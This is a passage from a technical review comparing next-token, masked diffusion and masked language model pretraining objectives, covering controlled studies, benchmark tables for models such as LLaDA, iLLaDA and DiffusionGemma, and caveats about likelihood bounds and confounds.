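To check whether these results hold at a larger scale, the researchers tripled the computation for the next-token models and two of the encoder-decoder variants. With blocks of 16, the diffusion loss was 0.262 nats higher than the next-token loss, close to the 0.257 they had predicted from smaller models. At the three largest of the original five budgets, the main kinds of model ranked in the same order by average accuracy on eight benchmarks as by loss. Likelihood is therefore a good guide to ability among these closely related models.

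### Perplexity across diffusion families

Likelihood is less useful for comparing models that work in very different ways. Researchers often report it as perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

*Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues, 2026) compared next-token prediction with three families of diffusion model: ordinary masked diffusion, uniform-state diffusion and Eso-LM. Uniform-state diffusion replaces tokens with random tokens instead of masks, so the model learns to correct wrong words and can revise its own text as it writes. Eso-LM is a masked diffusion model with causal attention, which lets it reuse earlier calculations and generate faster. To match the perplexity of next-token models, masked diffusion needed about 14 times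 as much computation, uniform-state diffusion about 23 times and Eso-LM about 32 times.

The multiple of 14 for masked diffusion is lower than the re-study's 17.8, although both studies used the same text, the same tokenizer and a similar training loss, and both scored models by the ELBO. Their transformer designs differed, so details unrelated to the objective can shift the multiple by several points.

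The figures for different families are also hard to compare because each comes from a bound on the likelihood, and the bound may be looser for one family than for another. Exact scoring cannot solve this problem for uniform-state diffusion, because those models revise tokens they have already written.

Sahoo and colleagues then trained a model of each kind with 1.7 billion parameters on 2.1 trillion tokens. The next-token model did best on all six benchmarks that use likelihood to choose among answers. On easy science questions, for example, it scored 72.7%, compared with 53.4% for uniform-state diffusion and 50.5% for masked diffusion. But after fine-tuning on 385,000 maths examples, the uniform-state model did best on GSM8K, a test of school maths problems, solving 65.8%, compared with 62.9% for the next-token model, 58.8% for masked diffusion and 33.4% for Eso-LM. The comparison controlled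 for decoding order, because all four models generated text from left to right, one token at a time, and partly for tuning, because the researchers searched for the best learning rates for each model.

The uniform-state model answered about 38 more of the 1,319 questions correctly than the next-token model. If the two models' mistakes were independent, chance would produce a difference at least this large about one time in eight, so this is weak evidence that uniform-state diffusion is better for maths than next-token prediction. The uniform-state model's seven-point lead over masked diffusion is harder to attribute to chance, and supports the paper's claim that perplexity can rank diffusion families in the wrong order. Even so, the result might reflect how well each model responds to fine-tuning rather than what it learned in pretraining.

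Sahoo and colleagues also found that uniform-state diffusion and Eso-LM offered the best quality at high generation speeds. They measured quality by generative perplexity, which is how hard the generated text is for another language model to predict. Repetitive text can score well on this measure because it is easy to predict. When Turok and colleagues compared decoding methods for a small diffusion model, an AI judge had a clear preference in seven cases, and generative perplexity matched that preference in only one. To check for this problem, Sahoo and colleagues measured the variety of the generated text, which was broadly similar across models but slightly lower for uniform-state diffusion.

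### The same network for both objectives

*Any-Order GPT as Masked Diffusion Model* isolates the objective more directly by training a GPT-style network with causal attention on both next-token prediction and masked diffusion. For masked diffusion, the researchers shuffle the tokens of each text into a random order, and the model predicts them one after another. The network receives each token's original position and the position of the token it must predict next. With the tokens in their usual order, the same procedure is next-token prediction, so the two objectives differ only in the token orders used for training.

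The any-order model still learned more slowly than the ordinary GPT. Neither model had bidirectional attention, so that cannot explain the difference. The result is consistent with Kim and colleagues' finding that ordinary text is harder to predict out of order.

When the researchers used left-to-right order for 10% of the training examples, the model got better at predicting both left to right and in random order. Larger shares improved left-to-right prediction but made random-order prediction worse. A little left-to-right training may help a model learn basic patterns of language that are useful in any order, but the paper does not establish why this happened.

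Using the same architecture for both objectives also has a drawback, because causal attention suits next-token prediction. With bidirectional attention, a prediction depends on which tokens are visible. With causal attention, it can also depend on the order in which the network received those tokens, even though the order carries no extra information. For a text of ten tokens, counting each order separately increases the number of distinct predictions from 5,120 to about 9.9 million.

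An any-order GPT with about 350 million parameters had a perplexity of 33.7 on a set of Wikipedia articles, compared with 30.0 for a bidirectional diffusion model of similar size. Averaging the GPT's predictions over 64 arrangements of the visible tokens lowered its perplexity to 30.2, so most of the difference came from the GPT's sensitivity to how those tokens were arranged.

A more complete test would train models on each objective with both kinds of attention. The paper didn't test next-token prediction with full attention over the preceding text, though it cites earlier work suggesting that this can also improve next-token models. Its experiments used models of up to about 350 million parameters and measured prediction and generation speed, so they don't show whether the slower learning affects reasoning or other tasks.

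### A checklist for comparisons

- Do the names of the objectives describe what the models learned to predict? Diffusion in blocks of four is much closer to next-token prediction than diffusion over a whole text.
- Did both models learn from the same text, starting from random weights?
- Did they use the same amount of computation, including attention, and was each the best size for that budget?
- Did they have the same attention and architecture? If not, does another experiment separate those effects from the objective?
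- Is each likelihood exact or a bound, and does it match the way the model generates text?
- Did both models get the same help with decoding and the same amount of tuning?
- Does the difference appear before post-training?
- Is it larger than the variation between repeated training runs?

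## Do masked language models learn better representations of text?

Masked language modeling prepares a model better than next-token prediction does for some language tasks, mainly those that require relating one piece of text to another. Most of this advantage disappears if a model trained on next-token prediction then gets some masked training. The best evidence comes from a 2025 study that trained both kinds of model on the same text.

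### BERT against GPT

Google released BERT, the best-known masked language model, in 2018. Developers fine-tuned it for each task by training it further on labelled examples. Masked models led on language-understanding tests until 2020, when OpenAI's GPT-3 performed new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, with no further training. Samuel (2024) recounts in *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners* that this ability, known as in-context learning, led many researchers and developers to abandon masked models.

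This history is weak evidence about the objectives, because the models also differed in size and use. The largest GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, while DeBERTa, a masked model released a month later, had 1.5 billion. People also wanted GPT-style models mainly for writing text, and BERT-style models for sorting and searching it. Masked models remained popular for sorting and searching. Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) report in *Seq vs Seq* that the basic version of BERT had 90 million downloads in March 2025.

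Models of similar size can still differ in how they were trained. DeBERTa used over three times as much training computation as the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 model, but its training text was only 78 gigabytes, compared with almost 700 for GPT-3. DeBERTa processed its text many times, for a total of a trillion tokens, but had to predict only 15% of them.

### The controlled study

Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, removed most of these differences. They trained models with 210 million, 610 million and 1 billion parameters on the same sequence of samples from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. A full training run took 42,000 steps and covered about 100 billion tokens. There were three training regimes:

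- next-token prediction with causal attention
- masked language modeling with bidirectional attention, hiding 20, 30, 40 or 50% of the tokens
- next-token prediction followed by masked language modeling.

The researchers then fine-tuned each model on four kinds of task, with three datasets for each:

- Classification: judging whether a film review is positive, whether two questions mean the same, or whether one sentence follows from another. The score is accuracy.
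- Tagging: marking the names of people, organisations and places. The score is F1, which penalises both missed names and false ones.
- Question answering: finding the answer to a question in a passage, also scored by F1.
- Retrieval: ranking documents by their relevance to a query. The score is higher when relevant documents come near the top of the first ten.

A "better representation" here means a higher score after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, so the score measures how good a starting point the model is. A probe leaves the model unchanged, so it would test more directly what the representations already contain. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers tried six learning rates for every model and dataset and repeated each run five times.

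These are the average scores, with a masking rate of 40% for the masked models:

| Task | 210M, masked | 210M, next-token | 610M, masked | 610M, next-token | 1B, masked | 1B, next-token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 84.9 | 82.8 | 87.0 | 83.6 | 88.2 | 82.7 |
| Tagging | 92.1 | 92.2 | 92.2 | 92.7 | 92.5 | 92.5 |
| Question answering | 49.4 | 39.3 | 62.8 | 42.1 | 70.3 | 44.5 |
| Retrieval | 75.8 | 72.8 | 79.6 | 76.2 | 80.0 | 78.7 |

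Masked training clearly helped with classification and question answering, helped somewhat with retrieval, and made almost no difference to tagging. The next-token model's half-point lead in tagging at 610 million parameters depends on the masking rate, since a model trained with 20% of tokens masked scored 92.8.

The advantage of masked training seems largest when a model has to connect separate parts of its input. At 1 billion parameters, the two models were almost equal at judging film reviews, with 92.9% for masked training and 92.5% for next-token prediction. At judging whether one sentence follows from another, the masked model scored 84.4% and the next-token model scored 71.9%. In retrieval, the masked model's lead came mostly from a dataset of long documents.

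The gap in question answering is partly due to one dataset, ReCoRD, on which the largest masked model scored 56.0 and the next-token model 4.9. Such a low score suggests the next-token model barely learned the task during its short fine-tuning of at most 1,000 steps. On the other two datasets, the average gap was about 13 points, half the gap in the table.

Small differences in these results may be due to chance, because the researchers trained only one model for each combination of size and masking rate. Their confidence intervals cover variation in fine-tuning but not in pretraining. The 1-billion-parameter masked models scored 68.4 in question answering at a masking rate of 20%, 62.0 at 30% and 70.3 at 40%. There is no obvious reason for 30% to be worse than both 20% and 40%, so chance in pretraining may change scores by several points.

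Next-token prediction also had advantages. After 5,000 steps, the 610-million-parameter next-token model led by 6 points in classification and 11 in retrieval, and the masked model overtook it only later. One likely reason for the early lead is that next-token models learn from more predictions in the same text. They were also less sensitive to the fine-tuning learning rate.

### Starting with next-token prediction

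The third regime combined the two objectives by dividing the same 42,000 steps between them. The results for the 610-million-parameter model were as follows:

| Share of steps on next-token prediction | Classification | Tagging | Question answering | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.0 | 92.2 | 62.8 | 79.6 |
| About 25% | 87.9 | 93.1 | 67.8 | 79.9 |
| 50% | 87.6 | 92.9 | 59.5 | 79.7 |
| About 75% | 87.1 | 92.9 | 61.4 | 79.8 |
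| 100% | 83.6 | 92.7 | 42.1 | 76.2 |

Spending about a quarter of the steps on next-token prediction gave the best average on all four tasks. The five-point gain in question answering is less certain than it looks, because masked training alone scored 65.0 at a 20% masking rate. The row for 75% is more informative. Replacing three quarters of the masked training with next-token prediction lowered the question-answering score by only about a point and did not lower scores on the other tasks. The loss would probably be larger if next-token prediction taught a model much less about language.

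(*Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) instead mixes the two objectives throughout training, to learn more from limited text.)

The researchers also tested the more practical case in which a developer already has a finished model. They gave the two 610-million-parameter models, each already trained for the full 42,000 steps, up to 22,000 more steps of masked training. The one that began with next-token prediction scored higher in classification (88.4 to 87.5) and tagging (92.7 to 92.1), but slightly lower in question answering (66.6 to 67.7). The difference in retrieval (80.7 to 80.5) was within the margin of error.

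Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues conclude that adapting an existing next-token model is currently the best way to build a strong encoder, a model that turns text into representations. Their results support only the weaker claim that such a model does about as well overall as the alternatives. That still matters to developers, because large next-token models are widely available and adapting one saves most of the training cost.

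### The objective or the attention?

Every model in the study had bidirectional attention during fine-tuning and testing, so it could use the words both before and after each word. The next-token models still did worse, but they had never used later words in pretraining and had at most 1,000 steps to learn how.

This lack of practice could explain much of the gap. It fits the pattern across datasets. A model that can look only at earlier words can still judge a short review from its last few words, but comparing two passages is easier when the model can use each to interpret the other. It also fits the results of combining the objectives, where a final period of masked training removed most of the disadvantage.

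However, the study can't separate the effect of training with bidirectional attention from that of the masked objective, because it always introduced the two together. Ordinary next-token prediction requires causal attention. *BidirLM* (2026) describes a hybrid called masked next-token prediction, which allows bidirectional attention by hiding tokens and predicting each one from the representation at the position before it, but this is still a form of masked training. The opposite test would be to train a masked model with causal attention and then fine-tune it on these tasks. The any-order GPT experiments trained such a model, but measured only its prediction and generation.

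Weller and colleagues found that changing a model's objective late in training may not be enough to match a model trained on that objective from the start. They trained pairs of models with up to 1 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens, changing only the objective and the attention. The masked models did better at classification and retrieval, and the next-token models did better at generating text. They then trained the finished models on the opposite objective for up to 50 billion more tokens, using masked next-token prediction for the next-token models. A masked model with 400 million parameters still beat a converted next-token model with 1 billion at judging whether one sentence follows from another.

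This seems to contradict Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, whose longest conversion used a similar amount of text, about 52 billion tokens. But that was about half as much text as they used in the original training, while the other study's 50 billion tokens were only 2.5% as much. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues converted their model for just 2,000 steps, or 5% of its original training, it also scored lower in classification than the original masked model, at 85.4 compared with 87.0. The masking rates also differed. Hiding 40% of 52 billion tokens gives a model about 21 billion predictions to learn from, while hiding 15% of 50 billion gives it 7.5 billion. Either difference could explain the disagreement.

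A third study suggests that next-token training can improve a model first trained on masked prediction. Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026), in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, adapted masked models to medical text. They trained one group on next-token prediction with causal attention, then on masked prediction for a tenth as long. A control group trained only on masked prediction, using the same data. On eight French medical tasks, the smaller model averaged 61.6 with the next-token phase and 58.9 without it, and the larger model averaged 64.2 with it and 63.0 without it. The gains in English were below one point, perhaps because the English model had already seen medical text in its original training.

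Touchent and de la Clergerie froze parts of the smaller French model during the next-token phase to find where the improvement came from. Freezing the first eight layers removed the benefit, while freezing the next seven did not. The benefit therefore depended on changes to the early layers, but this doesn't establish why next-token prediction changed them more usefully. They attribute this to learning from every token, whereas the control group learned from 30% of them in the main phase. A control group with as many predictions to learn from would test this explanation.

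They also tested the models without fine-tuning them. They inserted a made-up medical fact into a document and trained a probe to detect it from the model's single representation of the whole document. The probe was right 62.2% of the time for models with the detour and 51.6% for those without, which is close to guessing if half the documents contained the fact. So even by the stricter meaning of "better representation", more masked training is not always better. Masked training can also help a model answer reversed questions about facts, but none of these studies tested that.

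### Learning from examples in a prompt

Fine-tuning tests favour masked models because people have traditionally used them that way. In-context learning is a harder test for them because they have to perform a new task without changing their parameters. Samuel made DeBERTa generate text by adding masks to the end of a prompt, filling in the first one and repeating the process. With one example in the prompt, it averaged 68.4% on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks. The GPT-3 model of similar size scored 57.8%, and the largest GPT-3 scored 68.9%.

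DeBERTa did much worse on quiz questions without a passage to consult, answering 14.3% correctly compared with 26.5% for the smaller GPT-3. Samuel suggests that masked training does less to make a model memorise facts, because the visible text often contains the information needed to restore a hidden word. GPT-3 was also trained on a much larger collection of text, which may explain the gap, and DeBERTa's extra computation could explain its lead on SuperGLUE. The comparison does show that in-context learning doesn't require next-token prediction.

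*A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why both objectives can produce in-context learning. In its framework, a task is a source of paired inputs and answers, such as a mathematical function applied to random numbers. A model trains on T tasks with N pairs each, and must predict the answer in one pair from its input and some of the other pairs. It can use all N − 1 other pairs under the masked objective, but only the earlier ones under the next-token objective.

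The theory relies on several assumptions:

- The pairs within a task are independent of one another, and the training tasks are independent draws from a common pool.
- The order of the examples doesn't matter, so the transformer has no information about position.
- A small change in the examples or the input can cause only a proportionately small change in the prediction, and the same holds for the loss.
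- Training finds the model with the lowest possible training loss.

After training, the model sees k examples of a new task from the same pool. Liu and colleagues bound its excess risk, meaning how much worse it does on average than the best model of its type. For both objectives, the excess risk is at most a constant times

T^(−1/s) + N^(−1/d) + k^(−1/d) + 1/N

where s measures how varied the tasks are and d is the number of dimensions in an input and its answer together. More training tasks, more pairs per task and more examples in the prompt all reduce the bound. If the new tasks come from a different pool, the bound grows in proportion to the distance between the two pools, again for both objectives.

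The result rules out one possible argument for next-token prediction, that learning from examples in a prompt requires training on examples in sequence. It doesn't prove that the objectives work equally well. Two models can satisfy the same upper limit while one does far better than the other, and the constants may differ. The result also assumes perfect training, so it leaves out how hard each objective is to learn, which is the most likely source of a difference.

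The bound is also very loose. Liu and colleagues tested models on linear functions with 20 inputs and one output, so d is 21. Halving the term k^(−1/d) would take about two million times as many examples. But without noise, 20 examples are enough to work out such a function exactly, and both kinds of model came close to the standard statistical method once they had more than 20.

In these experiments, a masked model with bidirectional attention performed about as well as a GPT-2-style model on linear functions with and without noise, decision trees and small neural networks. This supports the theory where its assumptions roughly hold. Ordinary text violates several of those assumptions, because word order matters, neighbouring sentences depend on each other, and changing one word such as "not" can reverse the right answer. The theory's masked objective also hides only one answer at a time,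 while BERT-style training hides words throughout a passage.

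## Can diffusion language models match autoregressive ones?

At around 8 billion parameters, a masked diffusion model trained from scratch can come close to a good next-token model from 2024 on standard tests, but it falls behind after instruction tuning. Some much larger diffusion models do better, but the best documented of them started from the weights of next-token models, so they are weak evidence about pretraining objectives.

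### How a masked diffusion model writes

A next-token model runs once for each token it writes, from left to right. A masked diffusion model starts with a row of masks and replaces them over several runs, in an order that depends on its own predictions. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, describe the procedure for LLaDA-8B. Suppose someone asks how far Lily runs in 4 hours at 12 kilometres per hour, and the model has four steps to write the eight tokens of "She runs 12 × 4 = 48 km":

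1. The program places eight masks after the question.
2. The network predicts all eight tokens at once. It picks the most probable token at each position, and that token's probability is its confidence.
3. The program keeps the two tokens with the highest confidence and masks the other six again.
4. The network predicts those six with the two new tokens visible, and the program again keeps the best two. After four steps no masks remain.

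The model might fill in "She" and "km" first and leave "48" until it has filled in the numbers before it. Using fewer steps is faster but makes mismatches like "she sell" more likely. The program also never changes a token it has kept, so an early mistake stays in the text.

Nie and colleagues tested the confidence rule on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Before fine-tuning, LLaDA solved 64.7% of them when it kept its most confident tokens and 52.3% when it kept tokens at random. After instruction tuning, it solved only 12.9% with the confidence rule, compared with 72.0% with random choice. The researchers had padded short answers in the fine-tuning data with end-of-text tokens, so the model assigned those tokens very high confidence and filled in too many of them. They fixed this by having the model write blocks of 32 tokens from left to right and apply the confidence rule only within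 each block, which raised accuracy to 73.8%.

### Models trained from scratch

Nie and colleagues trained LLaDA on 2.3 trillion tokens and compared it with Meta's LLaMA 3 8B, a next-token model trained on 15 trillion, using the same evaluation for both. The two were almost equal on MMLU, a large set of exam questions. LLaDA did much better on GSM8K (70.7% to 53.1%) and on a set of Chinese exam questions (69.9% to 50.7%). LLaMA 3 did better on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks (57.6% to 49.8%), and on the short programming problems of MBPP (47.4% to 38.2%). They think differences in the training data explain LLaDA's strengths and weaknesses. If they are right, the comparison can't isolate the effect of LLaDA's objective, though it does show that the model is capable.

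They also trained next-token models on LLaDA's own data, which is a much better test. At about 1.5 billion parameters, the diffusion and next-token models had the same architecture and settings. For larger budgets, the researchers compared LLaDA with a 7-billion-parameter next-token model they had trained earlier. The two objectives gave similar results over six tasks and budgets of up to about 10²³ FLOPs. Diffusion was ahead on MMLU and GSM8K and behind on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge. The choice of data may have favoured next-token prediction, because the researchers had used small next-token models to decide how much of each kind of text to include.

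This result is hard to reconcile with the estimate that masked diffusion needs 13 to 16 times as much computation. Nie and colleagues reply that likelihood is only an indirect measure of ability, and that the estimate relied on a bound and came from experiments with much less computation. But Sahoo and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models with an amount of computation within the LLaDA study's range, and their next-token model beat masked diffusion on all six likelihood-based tests and on GSM8K. The disagreement could be due to the studies' different data or to the guidance Nie and colleagues used to improve LLaDA's scores. The evidence that masked diffusion matches next-token prediction when both are trained on the same data is therefore mixed.

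Nie, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained a successor called iLLaDA on 12 trillion tokens. It also has about 8 billion parameters, and it kept the masked diffusion objective and bidirectional attention throughout pretraining and fine-tuning. They compared it with Qwen2.5 7B, a next-token model trained on 18 trillion tokens. These are the scores before instruction tuning:

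| Test | LLaDA | iLLaDA | Qwen2.5 7B, scores in the iLLaDA paper | Qwen2.5 7B, its developers' scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 65.9 | 74.8 | 71.9 | 74.2 |
| Difficult reasoning (BBH) | 49.7 | 71.3 | 63.9 | 70.4 |
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 45.9 | 60.8 | 51.5 | 63.7 |
| Choosing a continuation (HellaSwag) | 70.5 | 76.6 | 79.0 | 80.2 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 70.3 | 81.9 | 78.9 | 85.4 |
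| Competition maths (MATH) | 31.4 | 38.4 | 41.1 | 49.8 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 35.4 | 50.0 | 56.7 | 57.9 |
| Programming (MBPP) | 40.0 | 57.8 | 63.6 | 74.9 |
| Average | 51.1 | 63.9 | 63.3 | 69.6 |

The claim that iLLaDA matches Qwen2.5 is based on the averages of 63.9 and 63.3. The iLLaDA paper takes its Qwen scores from an earlier paper on Dream, another diffusion model. The last column shows the scores reported by Qwen's developers, as quoted in the LLaDA paper. By those scores, iLLaDA trails by nearly six points on average and leads only on MMLU and BBH, by less than a point each.

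Neither set of Qwen scores is clearly the right one. For example, Qwen's developers gave their model 25 worked examples in the prompt for ARC-Challenge and 10 for HellaSwag, while LLaDA got none on either test. Someone would have to run both models through the same test code to settle this. But iLLaDA is behind Qwen on competition maths and programming by either set of scores.

Even a true tie would not mean that the objectives are equally good. Qwen2.5 was trained on 50% more tokens, but iLLaDA is about two years newer and may have had better training text, which could make up for a weaker objective. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked the compute for a fully matched comparison and chose to train iLLaDA for longer instead.

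### A scoring rule for multiple-choice questions

iLLaDA also had a special scoring rule for multiple-choice tests. To score a possible answer, the researchers mask all of it and look up the probability that the model gives to each of its tokens. They reveal the token with the highest probability, add the logarithm of that probability to the score, and repeat until the whole answer is visible. The model's choice is the answer with the highest total.

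The iLLaDA rule uses the answer's own tokens to find a favourable order, so the result isn't a probability of generating that answer, as Nie and colleagues point out. Turok and colleagues instead compute an exact likelihood, using a decoding rule that picks each position without looking at the answer. The iLLaDA rule treats right and wrong answers alike, so it doesn't reveal which one is correct, but a next-token model can't benefit from a favourable order in the same way.

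Scoring with the rule instead of the usual bound added 1.3 points on PIQA, 0.6 on ARC-Challenge and 2.3 on HellaSwag. The table's averages exclude PIQA. The other two gains raise iLLaDA's average by about 0.4 points, which is more than half of its lead over Qwen2.5 but far too little to explain its improvement over LLaDA.

### The gap after instruction tuning

After instruction tuning, Qwen2.5 was ten points ahead:

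| Test | iLLaDA | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 71.6 | 76.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 52.3 | 56.3 |
| MMLU-Redux (a corrected version) | 76.4 | 75.7 |
| GSM8K | 89.0 | 91.6 |
| MATH | 56.7 | 75.5 |
| HumanEval | 65.9 | 84.8 |
| MBPP | 58.0 | 79.2 |
| Average | 67.1 | 77.1 |

Nie and colleagues believe Qwen2.5 outscores iLLaDA mainly because it also had reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for producing good answers. They trained iLLaDA only to imitate example answers. The scores fit this explanation. Qwen2.5 leads by 19 to 21 points on MATH, HumanEval and MBPP, where a program can check answers and so supply a reliable reward. On the other four tests, its average lead is under three points.

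But reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap, because iLLaDA was already behind on these three tests before instruction tuning. The fine-tuning data may also have hurt its performance. On some difficult problems, iLLaDA kept writing that it would check its work and never gave an answer. Nie and colleagues blame training examples of step-by-step reasoning written by other models. They responded by making the model more likely to stop reasoning as its answer grew longer. Testing whether reinforcement learning explains the gap would require either giving it to iLLaDA or comparing iLLaDA with a version of Qwen2.5 that had none.

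### Models converted from next-token models

Developers can build a larger diffusion model more cheaply by starting from a trained next-token model. In *LLaDA2.0*, Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) converted two such models, Ling-mini with 16 billion parameters and Ling-flash with 100 billion. They treated next-token prediction as block diffusion with blocks of one token, then increased the block size in stages to 4, 32, 64 and 4,096 tokens, the length of a whole training sequence. After extensive training at that size, they shrank the blocks again so that the final models could generate text faster.

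Over 47 tests, the smaller diffusion model averaged 64.3, compared with 65.8 for the Ling model it came from. The larger one averaged 73.2, compared with 72.2 for its Ling counterpart. Scores on some individual tests changed much more. The smaller model's score fell from 79.9 to 64.2 on a set of logic puzzles and from 47.7 to 36.7 on a 2025 maths competition, but rose from 54.0 to 70.9 on a test of calling software tools correctly. Bie and colleagues also gave the converted models their own post-training, which could explain changes in either direction.

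Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes converting Gemma 4, a post-trained next-token model with 25 billion parameters, into a diffusion model. DiffusionGemma uses uniform-state diffusion, so it can revise any token until a block is finished. It starts with a block of 256 random tokens. At each step, it keeps its most confident predictions and replaces the rest with new random tokens. It stops once its predictions are confident and no longer changing, usually after about 12 steps. On a single processor, it generates 1,479 tokens per second, compared with 303 for Gemma 4 using a technique that speeds up generation.

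The conversion left the architecture almost unchanged, so DiffusionGemma can also write from left to right like an ordinary next-token model. Google DeepMind tested it both ways, letting every model reason before it answered:

| Test | DiffusionGemma, diffusion | DiffusionGemma, left to right | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME 2026) | 69.1 | 84.2 | 88.3 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 73.2 | 79.8 | 82.3 |
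| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 69.1 | 71.4 | 77.1 |
| Very difficult reasoning (BIG-Bench Extra Hard) | 47.6 | 59.1 | 64.8 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 96.3 | 96.6 | 96.7 |
| Customer-service tasks (Tau2 Retail) | 71.5 | 75.4 | 85.5 |

On the maths competition, the diffusion mode scores 19 points below Gemma 4, but running the same weights from left to right recovers 15 of those points. Most of that loss therefore comes from generating text by diffusion, not from abilities lost in the conversion. In programming and customer service, most of the loss remains in left-to-right mode, so the conversion also did some damage. The diffusion mode's answers were on average little more than half as long as Gemma 4's, so some of the difference may come from less reasoning.

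The last phase of DiffusionGemma's training combined reinforcement learning with training to generate text in fewer steps. This phase raised the average score on GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench by ten points. That makes it more plausible that iLLaDA would also gain from reinforcement learning, though DiffusionGemma started from weights that had already gone through Gemma 4's post-training.

We can't learn much about pretraining objectives from diffusion models converted from autoregressive ones, because their abilities may come from the earlier next-token prediction. DiffusionGemma's conversion used less than 10% as many tokens as Gemma 4's training. A drop in quality is also hard to interpret, because switching objectives partway through training may have caused it.

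In *PreDiff-LM*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) converted GPT-2 Medium, an early next-token model with 355 million parameters, into a diffusion model. It reached a perplexity below 50 in 8,000 training steps, while a smaller diffusion model that started from random weights took about 350,000. This suggests how much a converted model inherits from the original. When they instead gave GPT-2 Medium further next-token training with the same data and computation as the conversion, it reached a perplexity of 18.9, compared with 28.7 for the diffusion model. That comparison gives next-token prediction an advantage, because the starting weights already suited it.

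Conversions can test whether an ability learned through next-token prediction also requires writing from left to right. DiffusionGemma can still solve over two thirds of the maths competition problems while writing about 20 tokens per run, so that ability seems to depend only partly on left-to-right writing.

### Mercury

The boldest claims for diffusion come from Inception, about the Mercury diffusion models it sells. In *Introducing Mercury 2.5* (September 2026), Inception calls its new model the most capable diffusion language model on the market and, to its knowledge, the largest ever trained. It reports that the model's "intelligence" is 40% higher than Mercury 2's and comparable to that of the leading developers' cheaper models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5. It also says it has begun training a larger successor.

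Google DeepMind tested the earlier Mercury 2 for the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, which provides some outside scores for the model. At its highest reasoning setting, Mercury 2 scored 91.7 on AIME 2026 and 79.4 on LiveCodeBench, both slightly above Gemma 4. It scored 75.2 on GPQA Diamond and 48.9 on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, 7 and 16 points below Gemma 4. Google DeepMind is a competitor, but it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the results on which Mercury 2 beat its own model.

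These scores suggest that a commercial diffusion model can be good at maths and programming. They can't show whether diffusion pretraining is the reason, because Inception's announcement doesn't disclose the model's size, its training data, or whether its training started from a next-token model.

### The controlled comparison of March 2026

Vicentino's comparison, described earlier, has the opposite problem. It matches the training conditions well, but the models are tiny and it doesn't test their abilities. Both models trained on the same type of processor for 20,000 steps, with 32 sequences of 512 tokens per step, which is between six and seven passes over the 50 million tokens of children's stories.

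Vicentino gave both models the same number of training steps and describes their computing budgets as identical, but the diffusion model was larger, so by the usual formula its training took about a third more arithmetic. It took only 4.7% longer to train (113.0 minutes compared with 107.9). This shows that a step of diffusion training need not be slow, but the compute multiple depends mainly on how much a model learns from each step.

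The next-token model's loss on held-out stories fell to a low of 1.589 at step 14,000 and then rose to 1.622, a sign that the model had begun to memorise its training text. The diffusion model's loss was 3.412 at the end of training and still falling. These figures can't show which model learned more about the stories. As Vicentino points out, the two losses aren't comparable because the models had to make different predictions. The diffusion loss also lacks the weighting that would make it a bound on likelihood.

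Vicentino then generated 1,000 texts with each model. Of the next-token model's stories, 99.8% began with "Once", and only 3.3% opened with five words that no other story shared, compared with 93.4% of the diffusion model's stories. Vicentino concludes that diffusion produces more varied but less fluent text.

The objective may not have caused this difference, because the decoding settings also differed and only the diffusion model had a penalty for repeating itself. Also, "Once upon a time" is the most common opening in the training stories, so a model that has learned them well should use it often. Some of the diffusion model's texts began in the middle of a conversation, which adds variety but is not a good way to start a children's story. Beyond the openings, the texts differed little. The share of distinct word pairs was 29.7% for diffusion and 27.5% for next-token prediction.

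Vicentino trained each model only once, on one kind of text. The study is most useful as a starting point for others, since the code and models are public. Comparing the models' exact likelihoods, or their answers to questions about the stories, would show which had learned more.

### In-context learning and reasoning without next-token prediction

LLaDA's results are better evidence about what next-token prediction is needed for. Nie and colleagues tested the model before fine-tuning, with four worked examples in the prompt for GSM8K and five for MMLU. LLaDA had to follow the pattern of the examples, although it had never trained on next-token prediction. Work with DeBERTa had already shown that a masked model could learn from examples in a prompt, and LLaDA's results extend this to multi-step maths problems. To check that LLaDA hadn't seen the GSM8K problems in training, the researchers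 also tested it on a new set of similar problems, and they report that it kept its advantage over next-token models.

This level of reasoning therefore doesn't require next-token pretraining either. The evidence is less confounded for models that have only been pretrained, because iLLaDA's instruction tuning included reasoning written by other models, which were probably next-token models.

The results also give little support to critics who blame next-token prediction for poor reasoning. iLLaDA used a different objective and bidirectional attention, yet it was worse than Qwen2.5 at competition maths and programming. If the next-token objective were the main obstacle to reasoning, one would expect a diffusion model with similar test scores elsewhere to do better on these tasks. (LLaDA did beat GPT-4o at recalling the previous line of a poem, but that concerns the direction in which a model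 can use what it has learned.)

It is less clear whether diffusion pretraining would match next-token pretraining in the most capable systems. Bie and colleagues wrote in 2025 that diffusion models trained from scratch rarely exceeded 8 billion parameters and still trailed the best next-token models. They attributed this to less training data and less mature software. DiffusionGemma's results on long reasoning and customer-service tasks don't answer this question, because it was converted from a next-token model.

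Reinforcement learning may also be harder for diffusion models. The standard methods use the probability that the model assigned to its own answer, which researchers can usually only estimate or bound for a diffusion model. Bie and colleagues had the same problem when training their models on human preferences, so they used the ELBO in place of the exact probability. A diffusion model could therefore learn as much in pretraining as an autoregressive one and still end up worse at reasoning, if later training works less well.

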